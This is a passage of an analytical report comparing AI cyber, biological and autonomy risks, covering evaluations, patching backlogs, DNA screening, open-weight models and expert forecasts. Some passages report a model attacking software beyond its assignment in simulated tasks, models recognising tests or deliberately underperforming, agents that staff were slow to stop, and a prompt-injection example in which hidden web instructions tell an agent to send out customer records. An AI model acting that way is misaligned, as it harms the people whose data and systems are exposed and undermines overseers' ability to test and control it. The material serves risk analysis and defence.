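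Recognising a test can also make a model appear more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which it could attack software projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the targets might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody will be harmed, the test overstates the danger. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is so.

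Cyber and biology tests are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, because recognition alone doesn't enable it to produce a working attack. The model could still deliberately do badly, which might lead testers to underestimate its ability. Tests of tendency measure behaviour itself, which recognition can change in either direction. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is safe than a failed attack is that its hacking skill is limited.

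### Evaluators that cover several risks

Results are more comparable when a single organisation tests many models for several risks. Two Chinese organisations have done this on a large scale.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's first assessment, published in July 2025, covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. No model crossed the early-warning line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the line for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the areas using 13 models, seven of them open-weight. Biology was not among the five, so the report can't show whether it was still a greater concern than cyberattacks.

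Liu and colleagues found that models solved easy and medium hacking challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. In the same month, OpenAI gave a model its first "High" rating for cyber. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues tested only models available by the end of January. Differences in tools and computing budgets may also contribute. A developer trying to find the worst its own model can do has reason to devote a lot of computing and tool development to that model, while a laboratory comparing 13 models needs a procedure it can repeat for each.

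Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, monitors models from 15 developers. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, gave each model a "risk index" in each domain, which combined the model's ability with how safely it behaved. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber and 17% for chemistry.

These percentages don't show which risk was greatest. An index that rises from 20 to 30 grows by 50%, while one that rises from 60 to 78 grows by only 30%, even though it gains more points and ends much higher. Even within cyber, the measured increase depends on the test. The best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55 to 92, while the best score on a set of hacking challenges rose only from 25 to 40.

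Concordia found consistently low risk for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models in every domain, although these companies give some of their own models high danger ratings. The main reason is that Concordia's index gives a model credit for refusing harmful requests, whereas OpenAI rates ability first and then decides what safeguards are necessary. Concordia's approach is useful for judging what ordinary users can get from a model today. OpenAI's is better for planning against people who get around the safeguards, and for models that the company uses internally without them.

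Loss of control had the fastest-growing index in Concordia's report, but OpenAI gave its lowest rating to self-improvement until November 2026. The two organisations were measuring different things. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model may mislead people about what it can do or intends to do. OpenAI's rating measures a model's ability to do AI research. A model could be good at AI research whether or not it is honest, so neither measure can replace the other.

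### Whether cyber looks most advanced because it is easiest to measure

OpenAI has rated two generations of models Critical for cyber and none Critical for biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the newest model is Critical for cyber and High for both biology and self-improvement. Testers can prove that a model has done something dangerous more easily in cyber than in the other two domains, so the higher cyber ratings might partly reflect the quality of the tests.

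OpenAI could watch Astra break into a real browser, but to assess the model's ability to help with new pathogens, it has to rely on four indirect tests with uncertain pass marks. On one of them, which concerns the engineering of harmless viruses used to deliver genes, Astra scored 0.528, below the 0.600 pass mark that experts had recommended. If they had recommended 0.5, Astra would have passed. One pass would not have made the model Critical, but the result of this test depends heavily on a judgement that nobody can check by experiment.

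The strongest evidence on the other side comes from changes in scores on the same test, which don't depend on the pass mark. Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the virus-engineering test, the score was almost unchanged (0.529 and 0.528), and on a test of how coronaviruses enter cells it rose only from 0.43 to 0.45, even with a helpful-only model. If biological ability had risen as quickly as hacking ability, at least some of these scores should have risen more. SecureBio did find that Astra was better than Sol at reproducing published biological AI models, reaching 83% of the published performance compared with 69%. But that is largely a programming task, so the result fits the view that models are improving fastest at work they can do on a computer.

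Ease of measurement also doesn't explain the ratings for AI research. Software can grade much of that work, for example by timing how quickly a model trains a smaller one. Yet OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement in September, two levels below its cyber rating. OpenAI also rated a model High for biology in the summer of 2025, more than six months before it rated one High for cyber, even though hacking was already easier to test.

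Poor measurement can raise a rating as well as lower it. OpenAI treats its models as High in biology as a precaution and says further laboratory studies could change this. Uncertainty may therefore make biology look more dangerous at this lower threshold, where OpenAI assumes a model might help novices, and less dangerous at the higher one, where it waits for a model to pass its tests.

Cyber's lead in demonstrated ability is probably real. Ease of measurement may have helped to cause it, since developers can train models with the same automatic checks used to test them. But the size of the lead is uncertain, partly because some of the evidence is older. AISI's latest cyber results are from December 2026 and cover the newest models, while the largest laboratory trial in biology tested models from the middle of 2025. Comparing the best evidence in each domain therefore means comparing models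 more than a year apart.

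## Whether defences can keep pace in each domain

The harm a capable model causes also depends on what defenders can do in the time they have. Models have probably shown more dangerous ability in cyber than in biology or autonomy, but they also help defenders most directly in cyber.

| | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the same model help defenders? | Yes, by finding flaws before attackers do | Partly, for example in vaccine design | Yes, as a monitor, unless it shares the fault |
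| How fast can people fix a weakness? | Often weeks to write a patch, then months to install it | Months for a vaccine, years for factories | Hours to stop a model, longer to retrain it |
| Can they undo the damage? | Often, but they can't recall stolen data | They can't reverse deaths | Usually, if they notice early |
| Who must act? | Software makers, then every user | DNA suppliers, health agencies and vaccine makers | Mainly the developer |

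### From finding a software flaw to installing the fix

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use its Mythos Preview model on their own software before attackers had anything similar. About 50 initial partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depended on how fast they could verify, report and patch them.

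Finding a software flaw and fixing it are separate jobs. A model first reads the code and identifies a possible flaw. Someone then has to reproduce the problem to check that it is real and judge how serious it is. The finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers and by convention keeps the details secret for up to 90 days. The maintainers release a patch (a corrected version of the code), which everyone who uses the software has to install. Until users install it, attackers can still exploit the flaw, and they may be able to locate it by studying the patch.

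Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. These were the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Proposed by a model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
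| Patched | 629 |

The biggest delays are in checking the proposed flaws and patching the reported ones. About 88% of the reported flaws had no known patch.

Critics of Glasswing often cite a lower number of fixes, which comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the ledger lists 217 findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the 217 are part of the 629. The 629 figure is the better measure of patching because it includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix.

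The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. As of May 22, Anthropic had counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, according to a mailing-list message on Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about three. The number without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458, even though the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%.

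VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about software flaws. Its count of fixes also relies on the ledger. The low number of exploited flaws is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the thousands still secret.

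Some of the checking has also moved to maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside firm's review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. This is consistent with the outside firms confirming 94.2% of the findings they checked, because they had checked only about a sixth of all findings and their figure includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers didn't intend to fix.

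Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in one monthly release, a number it credited to language models' ability to find them (Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026)). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing its total for 2026 to more than 5,100 (Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026)). A year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft can pay engineers to do this work full time, whereas some of the volunteers who received Anthropic's reports asked the company to slow down.

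Even when Microsoft releases fixes quickly, its customers often take time to test that each update doesn't break their other software. The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before the largest releases. Customers can reduce the danger by installing the most important fixes first. By October, a US government list of flaws known to be exploited included only 26 of Microsoft's from that year. But attackers with better models may learn to exploit more of the others, which would make this approach less effective.

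AI can write patches too, but these still need careful checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the software did. Both models had low success rates, often closing one route but leaving another open, or adding a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The test didn't include simple flaws, and newer models may do better. Still, the result makes it unlikely that maintainers could safely clear the backlog by accepting AI-written patches without review.

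### DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccines

Vaccines take much longer to deliver than software patches, so it is better to stop a biological attacker before they have made a pathogen. Restricting access to synthetic DNA is one of the best ways to try.

Many laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers, some of which compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If one matches, a specialist examines the order, and the supplier checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This screening can stop an attacker who has an excellent design from a model but cannot make the DNA.

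Screening works best against sequences that resemble known threats. AI can help redesign a sequence so it looks different but does the same job, and a customer may also split an order into harmless-looking pieces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that upgraded screening software catches some of these sequences but must keep improving as design methods change. The Forum doubts that safeguards inside biological design tools would be enough, because an AI agent might ignore them, disable them or build a substitute for a restricted tool. A supplier's check still works in those cases, since the agent doesn't control the supplier.

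The rules on screening DNA orders have large gaps. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. When Panjabi wrote about a bipartisan Senate bill on screening in October, it had not moved since January 2026. That is why the AI company leaders who signed the June letter were still asking for a law. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a wider biotechnology law. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so a law in one country would make an attack harder but could not close every route. Some laboratories can also print short pieces of DNA on their own machines, so Panjabi wants the checks to cover those machines and automated laboratories.

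If prevention fails, disease surveillance determines how soon anyone responds. Doctors report unusual illnesses, laboratories identify the cause, and health agencies check whether cases have risen above normal levels. In 2023, Panjabi had to decide whether to alert President Biden after H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had agreed beforehand to alert the president if they saw sustained spread between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unusual rise, and did not alert him.

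Early detection matters because infections multiply. In the earlier example, where each person infects two others every five days, about 2,000 people have been infected after 50 days and 65,000 after 75. If a surveillance system detected the outbreak on day 50 instead of day 75, health workers would have about a thirtieth as many people to trace and isolate.

Vaccines would usually arrive later still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and countries first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In the example, about 2 million people would have caught the disease by then, and manufacturers would still have to produce and deliver billions of doses. AI may speed up a vaccine's design, but a better model can't easily shorten the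 time needed to test the vaccine on people and build factories.

Biology has one advantage over cyber in that far fewer organisations have to act. A government can regulate DNA suppliers much more easily than it can make every company and household update its computers. Prevention could therefore improve quickly once the rules were in place, though the response to a pandemic would remain slow.

### Isolation, monitoring and alignment training

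Developers have three main defences against a model that acts outside human intent. Isolation limits what the model can reach, so that a mistake or a deliberate attack affects only a test environment. With monitoring, people or other models watch what it does and stop it when something looks wrong. Alignment training is meant to keep the model from trying to cause harm, even when it could.

Isolation is the most predictable of the three. Meserole told Congress that a model and the software directing it can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, but limits on its computing environment and tools can be firm rules that contain the damage. He gave the example of an agent that can read private data, take in material from untrusted sources and send messages outside the company. Someone could hide instructions in a web page telling the agent to send out customer records. The theft becomes much harder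 if no single agent has all three abilities.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail too. Monitoring should catch what isolation misses, and models can do much of it, but a monitoring model with similar training might share the faults it is supposed to detect. Somebody also has to act on the warning. In both the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the people responsible could have switched off the agents quickly, but they were slow to notice the problem or to understand how serious it was.

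Alignment training is the only one of these defences that could still work after a model has escaped. It is also the hardest to check, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested.

A developer can respond to autonomy risks faster than defenders can respond to hacking or disease, because it can stop its own model or change its permissions without waiting for millions of customers to act. But the developer also profits from giving the model more work, and outsiders may not learn about a problem until it affects them. A developer can usually reverse damage to its systems if it finds the cause early, but not if it has already published the faulty model's weights, the parameters needed to run it.

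### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models can give attackers abilities that developers of closed models have tried to control. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests and comparing the release dates of models with similar results. One test had 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under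 seven months.

The four-month figure is more reliable, because AISI based the other on only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. When it made the estimate, no open-weight model had abilities like those of Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the estimate was not a prediction of when one would appear. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between January and April 2027.

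Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer block dangerous requests or ban users on copies that others run. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Meserole adds that a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers much of the ability but not the safeguards. If such training becomes easier, the lag could shrink further.

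Open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found during an intrusion into its systems. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to another company. But the hospital still has to fix the flaws the model finds, while an attacker can exploit them immediately.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. Even a good estimate for biology would be harder to interpret than one for cyber. A few extra months could allow software maintainers to patch thousands of flaws, but in biology that would be enough time to tighten checks at DNA suppliers and not enough to build vaccine factories. The lag also matters for autonomy, because someone who downloads a model can run it without isolation or monitoring.

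### Whether defenders win in the long run

Many security experts think that AI will eventually favour cyber defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives one of the clearest versions of the argument. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and fixed them all in one release in April 2026. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed, while defenders had to find all of them. This advantage shrinks if a model can cheaply find every flaw that a skilled person could. Mozilla also saw no flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it reasons that defenders can eventually find them all because the number of flaws is finite.

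The argument assumes that programmers don't add new flaws faster than models remove old ones. Mozilla concedes that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws might then multiply as fast as the ability to find them. Firefox is also a favourable case, because one organisation controls the code and can send updates directly to users. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can make patches and get them to users quickly.

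Cyber defences in many organisations can't yet keep pace. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that only 26% of critical flaws in Verizon's latest annual study had been fully fixed. Measured delays also suggest that defenders have little time to spare before open-weight models match closed ones. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day a new closed model comes out, the maintainers release a patch 90 days later, and a typical organisation takes another 87 days to install it. The organisation is then protected after 177 days, or nearly six months. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after seven months, the patch has been in place for about a month. If the model arrives after four months, attackers have almost two months to use the flaw.

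That estimate is optimistic for open-source software, since most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch. It is also optimistic when attackers already have access to a strong closed model and don't need to wait. But an attacker still has to find the same flaw and get past any other protection. Anthropic recommends measures that help even before a patch arrives, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed activity logs.

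The two views are compatible because they apply to different periods. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually, as models catch flaws before release, but it expects new danger in the meantime. The evidence for the danger is currently stronger because it rests on measured delays, while defenders' long-run advantage has been shown mainly in well-staffed projects such as Firefox. The dangerous period will also last longer for some organisations than for others. A browser may become very hard to attack within a few years, while a water company whose control system no longer gets updates will stay exposed until it replaces the equipment.

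## Whether unlike harms can be put on one scale

Defences against all three risks compete for the same money and staff, so a government has to decide which harms it most wants to prevent. The harms are hard to compare because most cyberattacks cost money, a pandemic kills people, and a model that people could no longer control might cause a kind of harm that nobody has ever priced. A common approach is to convert each harm into dollars and compare the expected losses.

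### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A cyberattack that costs $10 billion has a 50% chance of happening each year. A pandemic that kills 5 million people has a 0.1% chance each year. Experts disagree about whether an autonomy disaster that kills 1 billion people has a 0.0001% or a 0.1% chance each year. The example ignores any deaths from the cyberattack and any economic damage from the other two disasters.

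| Disaster | Expected loss per year at $10 million a life | Expected loss per year at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Pandemic | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Autonomy disaster | $10 billion to $10 trillion | $1 billion to $1 trillion |

The pandemic's expected toll is 5,000 lives a year. At $10 million a life, it is ten times as bad as the cyberattack, and at $1 million a life the two are equally bad. The comparison between the pandemic and the autonomy disaster depends on the disputed probability, not on the dollar value of a life. The autonomy disaster's expected toll is 1,000 lives a year at the lower probability, a fifth of the pandemic's, and a million at the higher one, 200 times the pandemic's.

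Economists usually work out the price of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Poorer people would pay less because they have less, so a planner who used local prices would treat a pandemic in a poor country as a smaller disaster than one that killed the same number of people in a rich country. Using a single price everywhere avoids this, but someone still has to choose it.

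The dollar value chosen for a life affects real estimates too. Righetti valued the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year in the bioterrorism estimate at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a life. At $1 million a life, the total would be $12 billion.

A price based on small risks also makes less sense for enormous losses. At $10 million each, a billion deaths would cost $10,000 trillion, close to a hundred times what the world produces in a year. No one could pay that, so the figure is no longer a price in the ordinary sense.

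### Why the largest expected loss may not come first in a budget

A planner with limited money needs to know how much of each loss the money would prevent. Suppose the same budget could reduce the cyber loss by 20% or the pandemic loss by 1%. At $10 million a life, the budget would save $1 billion a year if spent on cyber defence (20% of $5 billion) and $0.5 billion if spent on pandemic defence (1% of $50 billion). Cyber defence is the better use of the money even though the expected loss from pandemics is ten times as large.

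The planner should not necessarily spend all the money on cyber defence, because the first budget would probably pay for the easiest repairs. If a second budget reduced the remaining $4 billion cyber loss by only 5%, it would save $0.2 billion, and the planner should spend it on pandemics instead. The first budget should also go to pandemics if the pandemic programme were slightly better and reduced the pandemic loss by more than 2%.

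A 1% reduction in the risk of the autonomy disaster is worth $0.1 billion a year at the lower probability and $100 billion a year at the higher one. Depending on which is correct, the planner would put autonomy last or spend almost everything on it, so better evidence about that probability could be worth more than another safeguard.

The percentages are also hard to estimate. A company can compare its break-ins before and after it improves its defences, but nobody can count the pandemics that DNA screening prevented. A planner who funds only what has a measured effect will therefore tend to favour cyber defence, regardless of which defences prevent more harm.

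### Rare, irreversible and deeply uncertain losses

When a few events cause most of the harm, the average loss is very hard to measure. Suppose that out of 100 cyberattacks, 90 cost $1 million each, nine cost $10 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $102 million. Without the largest attack it is less than $2 million, so an analyst whose records omitted that attack would underestimate the average by a factor of more than 50.

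Waiting for more data doesn't help much with the rarest disasters. If the invented pandemic has a 0.1% chance each year, there is a 95% chance of 50 years without one. If its true chance were a thousand times lower, 50 years without one would be almost certain, so seeing none in that time would be only weak evidence for one estimate over the other. The cyber estimate is much easier to correct, because if the yearly chance were really 50%, there would be only a 3% chance of five quiet years.

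Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes how this could work: one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs, and decision-makers combine the results. The paper models losses as sudden jumps of random size instead of a steady yearly cost.

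*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, which is sensible because people who have spent months imagining a disaster may come to think it more likely than it is. The method should work best for cyberattacks, where underwriters can consult past claims and list the property at risk. They could do neither for an autonomy disaster, and a precise price might only hide how much they had guessed.

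Expected loss also treats a thousand pandemics that each kill a million people as equal to one disaster that kills a billion. But governments would learn from the first few pandemics, and the later ones might never happen. A disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, and forecasting can't determine how much weight those generations deserve.

Irreversible choices call for more caution than their expected loss suggests. A developer that holds back a model for six months can still release it later, but it can't recall weights once they are published. Some irreversible harms may involve no deaths. If AI systems took permanent control of governments but kept everyone alive, a comparison that counts only deaths would put the harm at zero.

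Deep uncertainty means that people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how to calculate them. One response is to average the competing estimates, but the most alarming one then tends to determine the result. Suppose a planner gives the lower probability for the autonomy disaster a 99% chance of being right and the higher one a 1% chance. The average is about 0.0011% a year, eleven times the lower estimate. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $110 billion a year, more than twice the pandemic's. Critics of speculative risks fairly object that anyone could move a risk to the top of the list by proposing a large enough disaster. But leaving out the higher estimate altogether would be reasonable only if the planner were almost certain that it was wrong.

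Another response is to rely less on rankings. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises governments for a "predict-then-act" approach, ranking threats by likelihood and impact, then preparing for those at the top. It argues that AI is hard to predict, because abilities can emerge abruptly and experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. A government could instead build abilities that are useful in many scenarios. A hospital that can work for two weeks without its computers, for instance, is better prepared for both a criminal gang and a runaway AI agent. This is good advice for the first part of a budget, but it can't settle how much to spend on defences that help against only one kind of threat. Vaccine factories would be no use against either the gang or the agent, and a government would still have to decide how many to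 build.

### What 272 experts thought in late 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts 24 AI risks on one scale. It reports a Delphi survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries gave anonymous estimates in September 2025. They then saw the group's estimates and reasons, and could revise their own answers in October and November; 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

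The experts considered two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments take no additional precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
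| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Unsafe competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and none fell below 5% even with mitigations. These figures should not be added together, because one event could count under several risks.

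The survey can't rank cyber risk against biological risk because it puts both in one category, "weapons and cyberattacks". That category also includes nuclear and autonomous weapons, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the survey's definitions. An expert who feared a pandemic and one who feared an attack on power grids could both have answered 21%.

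The survey doesn't give a separate figure for autonomy either. Its "dangerous capabilities" category combines a model's ability to copy itself and develop AI with hacking and weapons design, whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned model or an accident. The survey lists AI pursuing its own goals as a separate risk. The top two estimates are also too close to rank, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1–27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks).

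The definition of "catastrophic" also puts a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody in the same class as a pandemic that killed a million people. The hypothetical $10 billion cyberattack would count only as "severe", one level lower. The survey's designers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. Even the higher threshold is below the estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues used. An expert thinking of AI's contribution to that total could have given a much higher probability than one thinking of a single attack.

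In a separate question, all the experts were asked to name the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 23.5% chose concentration of power, the second most common. The experts therefore agreed much less about priorities than a ranked list suggests.

The survey also can't show where money would do the most good. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks falls by nine percentage points with mitigations, but risks that start high have more room to fall. Each expert may also have imagined different mitigations, and nobody asked what they would cost.

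### Forecasts of epidemics and cybercrime

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts estimated the chance of each of several global disasters. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of how much today's models add to biological risk.

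In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. In the resulting paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. The experts expected strong safeguards to bring the risk almost back to its original level. If they are right, the safeguards would remove most of the danger that AI adds, much more than the 1% reduction in the invented comparison.

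The most recent forecasts of cyber losses come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The experts predicted how much in cybercrime losses people would report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
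|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. Many respondents expected deception through fake voices, fake videos and messages written for each victim to be a main cause of the losses. The forecasts are therefore largely about fraud and are of little use for estimating the chance of a disastrous attack on a power grid.

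The two sets of forecasts can be roughly compared in dollars. Rapid AI progress adds $24 billion to the forecast cybercrime losses for 2031. The AI abilities in the biology study add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, which means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of at least $12 billion, half the cyber figure. If such an epidemic killed more than 200,000 people on average, the biology figure would be larger.

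This comparison is too crude to settle the ranking. The forecasts cover different years and assume different kinds of AI progress, victims don't report every crime to the FBI, and the biology figure excludes economic damage. But the comparison shows that cyber risk could plausibly rank first even at the higher price of a life, and that the ranking depends heavily on the size of an average epidemic.

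The 2026 survey also included a question about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon, the category that would include a biological attack, was less likely.

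The experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, this implies a chance of about 16% by then. The Delphi survey gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone by late 2030, even though it required a million deaths instead of 50 and the same $100 billion in damage. The Delphi figures include less tangible harms, and they are averages, which a few very high answers can raise. Still, the comparison suggests the Delphi figures are too high. According to the Delphi report, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried.

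For a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median expert in the 2026 survey gave these probabilities:

| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecasts don't separate engineered pandemics from AI acting on its own, so they can't be used to rank biological risk against autonomy risk. They suggest that the speed of AI progress matters a great deal to the worst outcomes. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

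### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

Some researchers predict how a disaster would happen without estimating its probability. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI may occur. It also describes two hypothetical attacks and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

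In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper says he thinks the broad forms a very harmful attack might take are fairly easy to predict, since companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

An investigation after an attack could prove that last prediction wrong, for example by finding that the attackers got help from a well-protected closed model. But "poorly safeguarded" needs to be defined before any attack, or people could call any model's safeguards poor once attackers had got past them.

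The prediction is more useful for choosing safeguards than for ranking risks. If Casper is right, protecting closed models better and taking care over which weights to publish would help against all three kinds of attack. The exercise can't show how autonomy compares with the other risks, because it concerns terrorism and so excludes disasters that an AI agent causes while pursuing another goal, such as passing a test.

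### Definitions that mix deaths and dollars

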